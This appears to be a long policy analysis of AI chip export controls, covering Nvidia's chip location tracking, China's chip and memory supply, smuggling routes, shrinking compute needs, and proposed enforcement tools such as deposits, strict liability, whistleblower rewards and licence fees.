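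Google appears to have adopted location tracking without a law requiring it. Two sources told Reuters that its parent, Alphabet, tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft and other security breaches (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). Google keeps most of its chips, so it bears the loss if one is stolen, whereas Nvidia has already been paid for a chip by the time a smuggler diverts it. If Google sells more of its chips to outsiders, it is unclear whether it will keep tracking them after the sale.

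Nvidia's power over neoclouds depends on their wanting the next generation of chips, and it is greatest while chips are scarce. The threat of losing its place in the queue would not deter a shell company that intends to buy once and disappear. A feature inside the chip would not have these limits.

### A seller that checks its own sales

If Nvidia runs the location checks, it will be investigating its own customers. It makes the chips, installs their secret keys, and hosts both the service that receives the data and the one that verifies the chips' signatures. Customers can read the source code of the program that runs on their machines, so they can see what it sends, but Nvidia decides what happens to the data after that.

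An outside verifier only partly solves this. Intel offers a service that can check Nvidia chips on Intel's own computers, but according to Intel's documentation, the reference data describing approved firmware still comes from Nvidia. An outsider can repeat the check but has to trust Nvidia about what the correct result is. That is hard to avoid, because only the manufacturer knows what it built. Nvidia could at least publish the reference data in a permanent public record, so that it couldn't quietly change an entry later.

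According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers*, the data goes to an Nvidia cloud service and includes not just location but also how busy the chips are, how much power they draw and what errors they make. Nvidia invests in some neoclouds, and competitors of those companies may not want Nvidia to see how much of their own capacity is idle. BIS will see location records in audits, but Nvidia hasn't said whether it will share any other data.

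Nvidia's new supervisors are mostly its own people. Nvidia has yet to hire its chief compliance officer, who will report to both the chief executive and the board. The head of a new national security team will report to the chief executive. The independent directors on the board's export committee may ask hard questions, but they also answer to shareholders, who gain when Nvidia sells more. Nvidia's own staff will continue to visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

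The conflict of interest would show up in small technical decisions. Suppose a neocloud claims that its chips are in Malaysia, and a server in Singapore checks this by timing their replies. A signal through ordinary fibre needs nearly 20 milliseconds to reach the closest part of China and return. An alarm set at 15 milliseconds would catch a chip there, but it would also flag honest customers with slow connections, who would complain. Raising the threshold to 30 milliseconds would reduce complaints but could let chips in southern China pass. An engineer could choose 30 for legitimate reasons, and nobody outside the company would know which chips had wrongly passed.

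Missing chips present a similar choice. A neocloud might buy 10,000 chips, enroll 8,000, and say the rest are in storage. The tool will correctly show 8,000 chips in Malaysia. Somebody has to compare that number with the sales records, including the server makers', and then decide whether to accept the explanation or stop supplying a customer who may want another 10,000 next year.

Letting Nvidia begin has some advantages. It knows the chips best, it can start sooner than a new agency could, and some foreign customers would rather send data to a supplier than directly to the US government. CSET wants an independent body to run the servers eventually, but it recommends that each company first use whatever method it prefers and that BIS decide after a testing period which methods to require. BIS would then need to test the methods itself. It could buy a few servers through an ordinary-looking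 company, move them to a prohibited location, and measure how long Nvidia took to detect the move.

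## Which limits would remain if every supplier cooperated?

If every supplier cooperated, governments could stop most chip smuggling, and designers would no longer build chips to fit just below a limit. But governments still couldn't recall a published AI model, stop developers from learning to train with less compute, or prevent China from making its own chips. Suppliers' commercial interests make some of these problems worse but didn't create them. Defenders of chip controls reply that the controls only need to slow rivals or raise their costs.

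### Published models

Chip controls can keep a developer from training a model, but once the weights are public, a government that later decides the model is dangerous can't delete the copies. Shepard (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that policymakers in Washington raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. A crackdown could keep American companies from using such a model openly, but it couldn't remove it from computers around the world. People also adapt published models. By August 2026 they had released more than 150,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to a Hugging Face count that Xu and colleagues cite.

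Running a published model still takes compute. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each, so a user needs at least 35 H100s to hold one copy. A small company can rent that many. But if each group of 35 chips can serve 500 people at once, a service with a million simultaneous users would need 70,000 H100s, and cooperative cloud firms would notice that customer. Chip controls can therefore limit who runs a published model on a very large scale.

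Many harmful uses need far less compute. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. No realistic chip control would stop a criminal from buying $1,000 of computing. The hardware needed to run a given ability also shrinks over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models' performance within a year or less.

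Even if every supplier cooperated, developers would still decide whether to publish their models' weights. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but kept those of Muse Spark private in 2026, while several Chinese laboratories have continued to publish theirs. Suppliers could help a little. Cloud firms could refuse to host a dangerous model, and Nvidia could remove it from Hugging Face once it owns the site. Nvidia could also stop promoting open models as a way to sell more chips.

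### How far open models trail closed ones

The value of controlling training chips depends partly on how soon an open model matches the best closed one. Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026 on its general index of ability, up from three months in its October 2025 estimate. Other measures produce different estimates. *How far behind are open models?*, a study posted on an internet forum, compares models on 17 tests, and the website *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

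| What the test measures | Months behind | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, Artificial Analysis index | 2–3.5 | June 2026 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| General ability, Epoch AI's index | 4 | January–May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Various abilities, public tests | 4–6 | 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Cybersecurity skills | 6–7 | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
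| Various abilities, private tests | 8–10 | 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* |

Developers can prepare for a public test, and its questions can end up in their training data, so private tests probably better predict how a model will handle unfamiliar work. Private tests also show open models further behind. The cybersecurity figure matters most for misuse. On that measure, software companies have about half a year to find and fix flaws in their products using the best closed models before attackers can download an equally capable open model.

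### The same ability takes less compute each year

Developers keep improving their training methods and data. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months).

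Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found a slower rate by training small models with the methods and data that were public in each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell about 44-fold in six years, halving about every 13 months.

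Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and training a model with a certain dangerous ability takes exactly 10^26 today. Running at 40% of their capacity, 100,000 H100s could train it in about 29 days. The table shows how many H100s a developer would need in later years to train a model with the same ability in the same time.

| | Halving every 13 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 5 months |
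|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| In two years | 28,000 | 12,500 | 3,600 |
| In four years | 8,000 | 1,600 | 130 |

At the middle rate, after two years the ability would take only an eighth of the compute at which the law applies, so a developer could reach it without being covered. Legislators could lower the threshold, but they would have to cut it by about 65% every year to keep up. The law would then apply to more and more companies, and inspectors would have to find clusters too small to stand out by their power use. Suppliers could help by reporting small sales as well as large ones, but they couldn't stop the compute requirement from falling.

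The small experiments behind these rates may understate progress in the largest models. Patel and Han's training runs used at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the threshold in the example, and left out methods that laboratories keep secret. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a new model design gives a 1.1-fold gain in a run of 10^20 operations but a fourfold gain at 10^25.

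### A sudden acceleration in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published pretraining results for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI tested all the models on the same sample of its own code and measured log-perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the text that comes next.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, find that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's best model fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has been falling by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that its best model typically gives to the right next token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises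 by about 17%.

Compute needs may not be falling seven times as fast, because predictions also improve when a developer trains with more compute, and these results alone can't separate that effect from better methods. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once while also using more chips. If so, much of the jump could be a one-off. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI acknowledges its test sample is small. An eight-month halving time is still a reasonable middle estimate, but the risk that it is too slow has grown.

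A compute threshold can also miss improvements from later training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. OpenAI's pretraining results changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from other sources. Epoch AI finds that GPT-5 was the best model available at its release, although it took less training compute than GPT-4.5. A threshold set between the two models' compute totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5.

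OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on how well their models predict text. Such a limit would account for better methods as well as extra chips. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's own results in reply, but he also points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Enforcing such a limit would require testing the model itself, so chip suppliers couldn't do it by counting operations.

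Falling compute needs weaken export controls less than they weaken thresholds. A better training method can help a laboratory with 100,000 chips as much as one with 10,000, so the larger laboratory can stay ahead. A government may therefore still be able to keep a rival behind, but it will find it harder each year to prevent anyone from gaining a particular ability.

### How many AI chips does China make?

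Reuters reported the research firm IDC's figures for shipments of data-centre AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the shares, and AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) gives the total as 2.008 million. The smaller companies' unit figures below are their shares multiplied by that total.

| Company | Share of shipments in China | Chips, January–June 2026 |
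|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (owned by Alibaba) | 7% | About 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | About 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (part of Baidu) | 4% | About 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | About 60,000 |

Counting chips exaggerates China's position because its domestic chips are weaker. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) puts Huawei's Ascend 910C at 60–70% of an H100's performance when running language models. If all of Huawei's half-year shipments had been 910Cs, they would have equalled 340,000–400,000 H100s. Google shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the following quarter alone. The 910C has about a seventh of the throughput of Nvidia's newer B300 on 4-bit numbers, a format that saves memory and time. By that measure, Huawei's shipments would have equalled only about 82,000 B300s.

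These conversions are rough, since Huawei sells several chips and performance depends on the task. Shipments also differ from production, because some of Huawei's chips may contain silicon that TSMC made before it discovered where its products were going. The Nvidia count is hard to reconcile with the company's accounts, which show little revenue from data centres in China, so it may include cheaper cards. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that domestic chips now have most of the Chinese market but Nvidia's remain dominant for training the most advanced models, a distinction that probably matters more for controls.

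### The memory bottleneck

Chinese companies struggle to get the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reports that no Chinese manufacturer makes it in volume yet, although Huawei ships its own version without naming the manufacturer. Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, will largely use memory from Samsung and SK hynix. American rules bar both companies from selling this memory to China. Huawei has asked some customers to find the memory themselves, according to Stan (2026) in *HBM smuggling*, which is based on reporting by The Information.

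Stan describes one way smugglers get restricted memory into China. A chip design firm makes processors too weak for data centres, and packaging companies elsewhere in Asia attach the memory to them. American rules classify the package by its processor, so it can travel to Hong Kong as a harmless chip. Couriers take it to the mainland, where technicians heat the package, remove the memory and discard the processor. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp along the way.

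A Shenzhen broker told The Information that the price of one unit of memory had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. At that price, a chip that used six units would need about $24,000 of memory. For comparison, a complete Huawei 950DT card costs just over $37,000, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The account of smuggling relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, so the size of the trade is unclear.

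Suppliers could do more about memory than about published models or better training methods. A packaging company asked to attach scarce memory to a nearly useless processor has good reason to ask why. The US government could close this gap by controlling the memory regardless of which chip it is attached to. Equipment makers can also influence China's future production through the machines they still lawfully sell and service there.

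### Did export controls speed up China's chip industry?

Critics say that export controls push China to build the industry that will make the controls useless. Recent figures fit that claim. Huawei's chip shipments in China rose from just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 a year later, and nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more. Nvidia's shipments fell by 44%, or about 530,000 chips. Huawei's growth offset roughly half of that fall by number of chips.

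But Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry long before October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its 2015 plan, *Made in China 2025*, called for greater self-sufficiency. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) attributes Nvidia's decline to Chinese policy as well as American restrictions. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, likewise cites geopolitics and the push for self-reliance.

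When the United States allowed H200 sales in 2026, the Chinese government restricted them. This is the best evidence that Huawei would have kept gaining even under looser American rules. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened without any controls, because by then Chinese officials had seen Washington cut off ZTE and Huawei and knew it could do the same to others. Private companies that preferred Nvidia also had little reason to help Huawei improve its software while they could buy better chips.

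The controls probably sped up an effort that was already under way, mainly by giving Chinese designers more customers. Restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory have the opposite effect, because they limit how many chips those designers can deliver. In September 2026 Huawei's quoted prices for the 950DT were 20–50% higher than two months earlier, and Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20–30%. Companies that can raise prices that quickly have enough customers but are short of supplies. The critics may still prove right in the longer term if Chinese companies solve their memory and manufacturing problems.

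### Distillation and training over many sites

A developer can also make up for a lack of chips with distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek demonstrated the technique in January 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 model, to improve the reasoning of smaller models from Alibaba and Meta.

Distillation needs surprisingly little compute. Suppose each of 800,000 examples is 10,000 tokens long and the smaller model has 70 billion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so

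6 × (7 × 10^10 parameters) × (8 × 10^9 tokens) = 3.4 × 10^21 operations.

A hundred H100s running at 40% of their capacity could do this in about a day, and nobody could detect it from chip sales. But the smaller model first had to learn most of what it knows in ordinary training, which took far more compute. It is also unclear how much of the Chinese laboratories' progress comes from copying American models. American laboratories can look for accounts that collect unusually large numbers of answers, but that doesn't help against distillation from open models.

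A developer could also spread a training run over many smaller sites to avoid attention. The main difficulty is the slow connection between sites. In the earlier example of a 1-gigabyte-per-second link, chips waited 140 seconds after each ten-second round of calculation. If they exchanged results once every 500 rounds, they would calculate for 5,000 seconds between exchanges and spend less than 3% of the time waiting.

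Google DeepMind researchers tested a method of this kind on small language models in 2023. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on chips spread over three continents, using less than 1% of the compute needed to reach the European Union's threshold. That run doesn't show that the method would work for a frontier model, but it makes rules that count each site separately look risky. If cloud firms cooperated by sharing customer lists, they could notice one company renting modest amounts of compute from all of them.

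### Have controls slowed Chinese laboratories?

Defenders of export controls argue that a laboratory with fewer or worse chips will take longer to reach a dangerous ability, pay more for it and serve fewer users, though they don't claim that the controls can stop Chinese AI. For 4-bit work, a laboratory would need about seven Huawei 910Cs to replace one B300, along with extra power and space.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, ran out of capacity in July 2026, but export controls may not have caused that shortage. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for AI models' output appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply it, and memory is scarce everywhere. Liang's statement is better evidence than Moonshot's shortage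 that export controls constrain Chinese laboratories, because he named the embargo as the cause.

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of the possible delay. Suppose a laboratory has a third of a competitor's compute, both double their chip capacity every nine months, and better methods halve the compute needed every eight months. The laboratory then reaches each new ability later than its competitor by

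log2(3) ÷ (1/9 + 1/8) = 6.7 months.

That is within the range of measured gaps between open and closed models, though those gaps also reflect differences in money, talent and data. Some Chinese laboratories also have better access to compute than the controls are meant to allow, because they rent chips abroad and smuggling supplies perhaps a third of the computing power in China. If suppliers had prevented all the smuggling, the delay would have been about two and a half months longer by the same formula.

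Faster progress shortens the delay. If better methods halved compute needs every four months instead of every eight, the laboratory with a third of the chips would be only 4.4 months behind. Its competitor's best model would be just as far ahead in ability, but governments and software companies would have less time to prepare before others caught up.

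## What could bring suppliers' profits into line with the rules?

Governments could make suppliers lose money when their products reach forbidden buyers, and make sales easier for suppliers that can show where their products are. Deposits tied to a chip's location and penalties for careless checks on customers look the most promising, because neither requires proof of what an executive knew. These measures suit export controls best. A limit on domestic AI development would cost suppliers sales however carefully they checked their customers, and neither fines nor rewards would make up for that loss.

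### Liability without proof of knowledge

A chip designer or server maker usually pays nothing when a later owner diverts its products, unless officials can show that it knew. BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose even civil penalties without such evidence, according to *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025).

Two House committees questioned Jensen Huang under oath on 1 December 2026. They counted 122 instances of "I don't know" and 138 of "I do not recall" in the record, according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026). He did not know, for example, how many chips Megaspeed had bought. Lawmakers accused him of "willful blindness", according to Schifrin's *'Willful blindness': Lawmakers accuse Huang of not taking national security seriously* (2026). The head of a company with so many customers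 may well not know such details, but under the present rules it is also safest for the company if he doesn't.

Congress could remove that advantage by making suppliers pay for diverted chips even if they didn't know about the diversion. Suppose a distributor orders 100 chips from a designer that earns 75 on each, and 20 of them will end up in China. The designer now expects to pay nothing for those 20. If it were fined 200 for each diverted chip that investigators found, and they found a quarter of them, it would expect to pay 1,000. A check that cost 200 and stopped 15 of the diversions would cut its expected fines by 750.

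In a shortage, other customers would buy those 15 chips, so the check would leave the designer 550 better off. In a slump, the designer would lose 1,125 of profit on them and would do better without the check, unless investigators found at least 44% of diverted chips. Liability without proof of knowledge therefore needs to be combined with better detection.

Strict liability could also discourage legal sales, since a designer that can't tell honest buyers in Malaysia from smugglers might stop selling there altogether. One remedy is to excuse a supplier that has carried out a set list of checks, though companies would then have an incentive to complete the list and look no further. CNAS stops short of recommending strict liability. It wants Nvidia and others to adopt stronger checks voluntarily and show their plans to BIS, which would verify that they follow them. Some chip companies already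 forbid resale by contract and audit their distributors' sales data, measures they adopted to keep chips out of Russia.

### A refundable deposit

A deposit would work regardless of what the supplier knew. The buyer or seller of a controlled server would pay it when the server left the factory and get it back as signed, timed replies from the chips showed that they were in a permitted country.

The right size depends on what smugglers can earn. In 2025, a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips sold in China for about $489,000, roughly 50% above the American price, according to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. That implies an American price of about $326,000 and a premium of $163,000. Ignoring the smuggler's other costs, diversion stops paying when

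deposit × chance of losing it = premium.

A deposit of $163,000 would be enough to deter a smuggler who always lost it, but if he could fool the check half the time, the deposit would have to equal the full price of the server.

| Smuggling premium | Deposit needed if the smuggler always loses it | If he loses it 80% of the time | If he loses it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% ($81,500) | $81,500 | $102,000 | $163,000 |
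| 50% ($163,000) | $163,000 | $204,000 | $326,000 |
| 100% ($326,000) | $326,000 | $408,000 | $652,000 |

If the deposit stopped most smuggling, however, the premium would rise as Chinese buyers bid more for the few servers that still arrived. With a deposit of $163,000, any price above $489,000 would make diversion profitable again. A regulator would therefore have to estimate what a Chinese laboratory would pay if smuggled servers became much scarcer. A deposit that turned out too small would still make smuggling more expensive.

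If the deposit were refunded early, a smuggler could keep a server in Malaysia for a month, collect the money and then ship the server to China. The regulator could prevent this by returning a quarter of the deposit at the end of each year for four years. An honest buyer who financed the deposit at 8% interest would pay about $32,600 over that time, or 10% of the server's price, which is a lot for a small cloud firm. A bond, under which an insurer promises to pay if the server goes missing, would cost the buyer about $8,000 at 2% a year on the outstanding amount. Because the insurer could lose money, it would want to inspect a new company with no customers before covering it.

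The supplier's own profit is hardly at risk if the buyer pays the deposit. But if the supplier pays it and expects one server in five to disappear, it expects to lose an average of $32,600 on each server it sells. A server maker with an 11% margin earns about $36,000 on a $326,000 server, so selling to a customer that risky would wipe out nine-tenths of that profit. This would be a much larger change for server makers, whose thin margins make smugglers' offers so tempting, than for Nvidia.

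The scheme depends on checking where chips are, so it would do nothing about chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia. Honest owners would need a way to appeal when a network fault made their chips look missing. Regulators could also use a test proposed by Avellar and Grunewald that requires owners to send back randomly chosen chips at short notice, which an owner with only dummy servers could not do.

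### Rewards for people who report violations

Engineers, warehouse staff and sales employees often see chip smuggling that inspectors miss, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay them to report it. Republican Senator Mike Rounds and Democratic Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill in April 2025, and the Senate has since passed it unanimously and sent it to the House, according to Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*.

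A person whose original information led to a fine of more than $1 million could receive 10–30% of it. BIS would have to decide within 60 days whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. It would also have to update the whistleblower every 30 days. Foreigners could claim rewards too, which matters because most violations happen abroad. In the Supermicro case, smugglers allegedly diverted servers worth at least $510 million. The maximum fine on those sales would be just over $1 billion, and the reward at least $100 million.

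The act would make suppliers more likely to be caught. Insiders can also provide emails and accounts of conversations that show what a company knew, so rewarding them would make the existing knowledge standard easier to meet. A manager planning to ignore a suspicious order would have to consider that any colleague could earn a large reward by reporting it.

The model is the whistleblower programme that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, has run since the financial crisis. It has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, about $5 million each on average. In one case, three insiders shared $83 million after revealing that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The programme has helped to collect penalties, but the crimes it has prevented are harder to count. Grunewald cites research suggesting that it has reduced fraud in financial reporting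 and deterred insider trading, though he notes that few people have studied its effects.

In securities fraud cases, the SEC mostly fines firms that have money in the United States, whereas many chip smugglers use small resellers in Singapore or Malaysia. If BIS can't collect a fine, the whistleblower gets nothing. The act would therefore do much more to expose wrongdoing at large companies, such as server makers, than at two-person shell companies.

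Fines would also pay for the programme. The *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) warns that BIS might pursue unjust penalties if it could spend the money freely, and recommends restricting the fund to rewards and administrative costs. CNAS would go further and let private people sue violators on the government's behalf, as an existing law already allows in cases of fraud against the government. Such cases produced about 90% of the $2.2 billion recovered under that law in 2022. But a federal judge in Florida ruled these lawsuits unconstitutional in 2024, and the government appealed. Grunewald contributed to several of these proposals, including CNAS's work on smuggling, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

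### Easier licences for chips that can be checked

The instruments so far mostly rely on threatening suppliers, but rebuilding.tech proposes rewarding them with lighter export restrictions on chips that have approved security features.

The proposal builds on an exception in the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system that let a company in a middle-tier country import up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The proposal would cut this limit to 200 in countries where diversion seemed likely, but keep it at 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate. At the proposal's price of $25,000 per chip, the certificate could bring the chip maker up to $37.5 million a year in extra sales to each customer. The chip maker would have to prove to BIS that its security feature worked, and BIS could withdraw the certificate if someone found an easy way round the feature.

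BIS used a similar incentive in 2016, when it exempted data from the usual export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a strict standard. All the major American cloud firms now sell services that meet that standard. The Trump administration has abandoned the system of tiers, but BIS could apply the same idea to its November 2026 rule, which requires licences for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. It could issue licences faster for chips that met a set standard. A local cloud firm that would otherwise wait months for a licence would then have a strong reason to buy those chips.

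*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that getting chip makers to adopt such features is a bigger obstacle than designing them, and that access to more markets would give them a commercial reason to do so. That is plausible when chips are plentiful. During a shortage, access to more markets is worth much less to Nvidia because it can sell the same 1,500 chips to another buyer.

Suppliers would also have a reason to seek easy certificates for weak features. rebuilding.tech tries to limit this risk by tightening the rules for uncertified chips instead of loosening them for certified ones, and by leaving out China and Russia, whose governments have the resources to break the protection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests, more optimistically, that the hardware would constrain even hostile users. The more cautious approach seems wiser, because today's chips have little protection against an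 owner with a good laboratory.

The January 2026 rule on H200 sales shows that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can make a licence easier to get while imposing real duties in return. The rule requires testing by a laboratory that has no financial interest in any party to the sale and chooses its own samples. BIS could require the same independence of anyone who certifies a location check.

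### Who should pay for security and enforcement?

Public money would do little to speed up location checks, because the firmware would cost less than $1 million and Nvidia can easily afford it. It would help more with tamper-proof enclosures and other hardware that may need years of research and that few customers would choose to buy. A government could fund prototypes, or promise to buy the first secure chips for its own data centres. But paying Nvidia to do the work might subsidise research that an extremely profitable company could have funded itself.

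The government would probably make better use of the money by paying outside researchers to attack the design. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) recommends reviewers with no ties to chip makers, since chip makers want to keep costs low and avoid disrupting their customers. It also suggests that chip makers pay the bounties for any flaws. If a company owed $10 million for each working attack, it would gain by spending $5 million on a design that prevented one.

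The White House has requested $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security for the 2027 financial year, nearly double the 2026 budget, but Avellar and Grunewald think that even this would not be enough. Licence fees could provide steadier funding, although Congress would first have to change the law that forbids them. If companies applied to export $100 billion of chips a year, a 0.45% fee would cover the $450 million.

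BIS would have to charge the fee on every application, including those it refused. On an application to export $1 billion of chips, it would then receive $4.5 million whatever it decided. Under the 25% duty on chips bound for China, by contrast, the government receives $250 million on a sale of that size if officials approve it and nothing if they refuse. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the duty and the easier licences have the same performance thresholds, so the government stands to earn from the chips it made easier to export.

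Even a flat fee would bring in less money if BIS were strict, because companies don't apply for licences they expect it to refuse. Congress could guarantee BIS a minimum budget. CNAS suggests that fines could also cover the cost of enforcement, and calculates that penalties on just 2,100 smuggled H100s a year would pay for the budget increase it supported for 2026. But income from fines would fall if enforcement reduced smuggling.

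### Which companies should have the duties?

In a shortage, TSMC and the makers of high-bandwidth memory probably have the least reason to evade a rule, because they can sell a barred customer's allocation to someone else and so lose little. They know how many processors and memory stacks they supply, but seldom where the finished servers go. Server makers and cloud firms know much more about the final buyer, but they also have more to gain from not asking who it is.

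One option is for TSMC and the memory makers to report quantities to BIS, which would compare them with what designers and server makers said they had sold. A server maker could still lie about a customer, but hiding thousands of chips would be harder if a company with no interest in the sale had already counted them. TSMC's failure to recognise who was behind Sophgo's order suggests that manufacturers shouldn't have to judge customers on their own.

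Chips could also be counted at the distribution stage. Nvidia's chips pass through only a few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, before they reach a scattered network of small resellers. CNAS proposes that owners report to BIS whenever more than 100 controlled chips change hands or location and a foreign company or place is involved. Each report would give the chips' serial numbers and new owner, and BIS would keep the reports in a database. Large sellers probably have this information already, so the extra cost should be small.

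Companies outside the chip trade could also help. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* warns that enforcement already reaches shipping agents, financial institutions and data-centre operators. A bank that accepts servers as collateral has an especially good reason to check that they are still in place, since it can't recover its loan from servers that have been moved to China.

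Independent auditors could check all these records, but BIS has no system for accrediting them. If suppliers chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors would have a reason to keep them happy. BIS could avoid this by assigning auditors and collecting their fees itself.

### Banks and drug chemicals

Governments have made companies police their customers before. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws require banks to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious activity. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 financial year, according to the US Treasury's financial crimes network.

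Anti-money-laundering rules have had poor measured results. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1%, and probably about 0.2%, of the money criminals laundered through the financial system. The financial crime researcher Ronald Pol calculated in 2020 that compliance cost more than a hundred times as much as authorities recovered from criminals. Neither figure includes crimes that the rules deterred. Banks also dropped whole groups of honest customers, including firms that sent migrants' earnings to Somalia, because checking them cost more than their business was worth. Chip suppliers could drop small buyers in South-East Asia for the same reason.

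Banking law offers a useful middle course on liability. Authorities can punish a bank for poor checks without showing that its managers knew about a particular crime. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $3 billion, largely over such failures. Prosecutors found that it had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored. A similar rule for chips would let BIS fine a server maker that never asked why a small company wanted $2.5 billion of servers.

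Chips should be easier to follow than money. A bank handles vast numbers of payments that look alike, while each AI chip can be identified individually and needs a data centre with a large power supply. Epoch AI's middle assumption is that outsiders already discover about a quarter of chip smuggling, far more than the share of laundered money that authorities seize. But a chip maker loses control of a chip once it is delivered, while a bank can freeze an account at any time. Bank supervisors also have regular access to banks' records, and BIS has no comparable access to records at Nvidia or Supermicro.

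The control of drug ingredients is closer to chip governance because it relies on a physical chokepoint. A 1988 US law required sellers of chemicals such as ephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine, to keep records and report suspicious orders. In 1995 the government shut down two suppliers that had provided more than half of the ingredients used to make the drug nationwide. *The War on Drugs* (2009), by Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia, found that, as a result, the price of methamphetamine tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by half.

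The price returned to normal within four months, and purity and admissions had nearly returned to their earlier levels within 18 months. Drug makers had found other sources. Shutting down one large chip-smuggling route might likewise have a dramatic effect that soon fades as new shell companies replace the old ones.

Nobody can replace Nvidia or TSMC as quickly as drug makers replaced two chemical suppliers, so controls at the chip companies could last longer. But drug users have to keep buying, whereas a smuggled server works for years. Closing a smuggling route would therefore slow the growth of China's stock of chips without reducing the stock it already has.

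### Objections and replies

Honest buyers would pay for much of this. Richard Rudometkin, the sales executive with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed proper screening now faced a new layer of compliance, and he worried that the American rules were "vilifying an entire region". Checks on individual chips would partly address this concern, because officials who can see where a customer's servers are have less reason to restrict the whole country. A company with a good record should also get a cheaper bond. New local firms would still pay more than Microsoft, and some might never enter the market.

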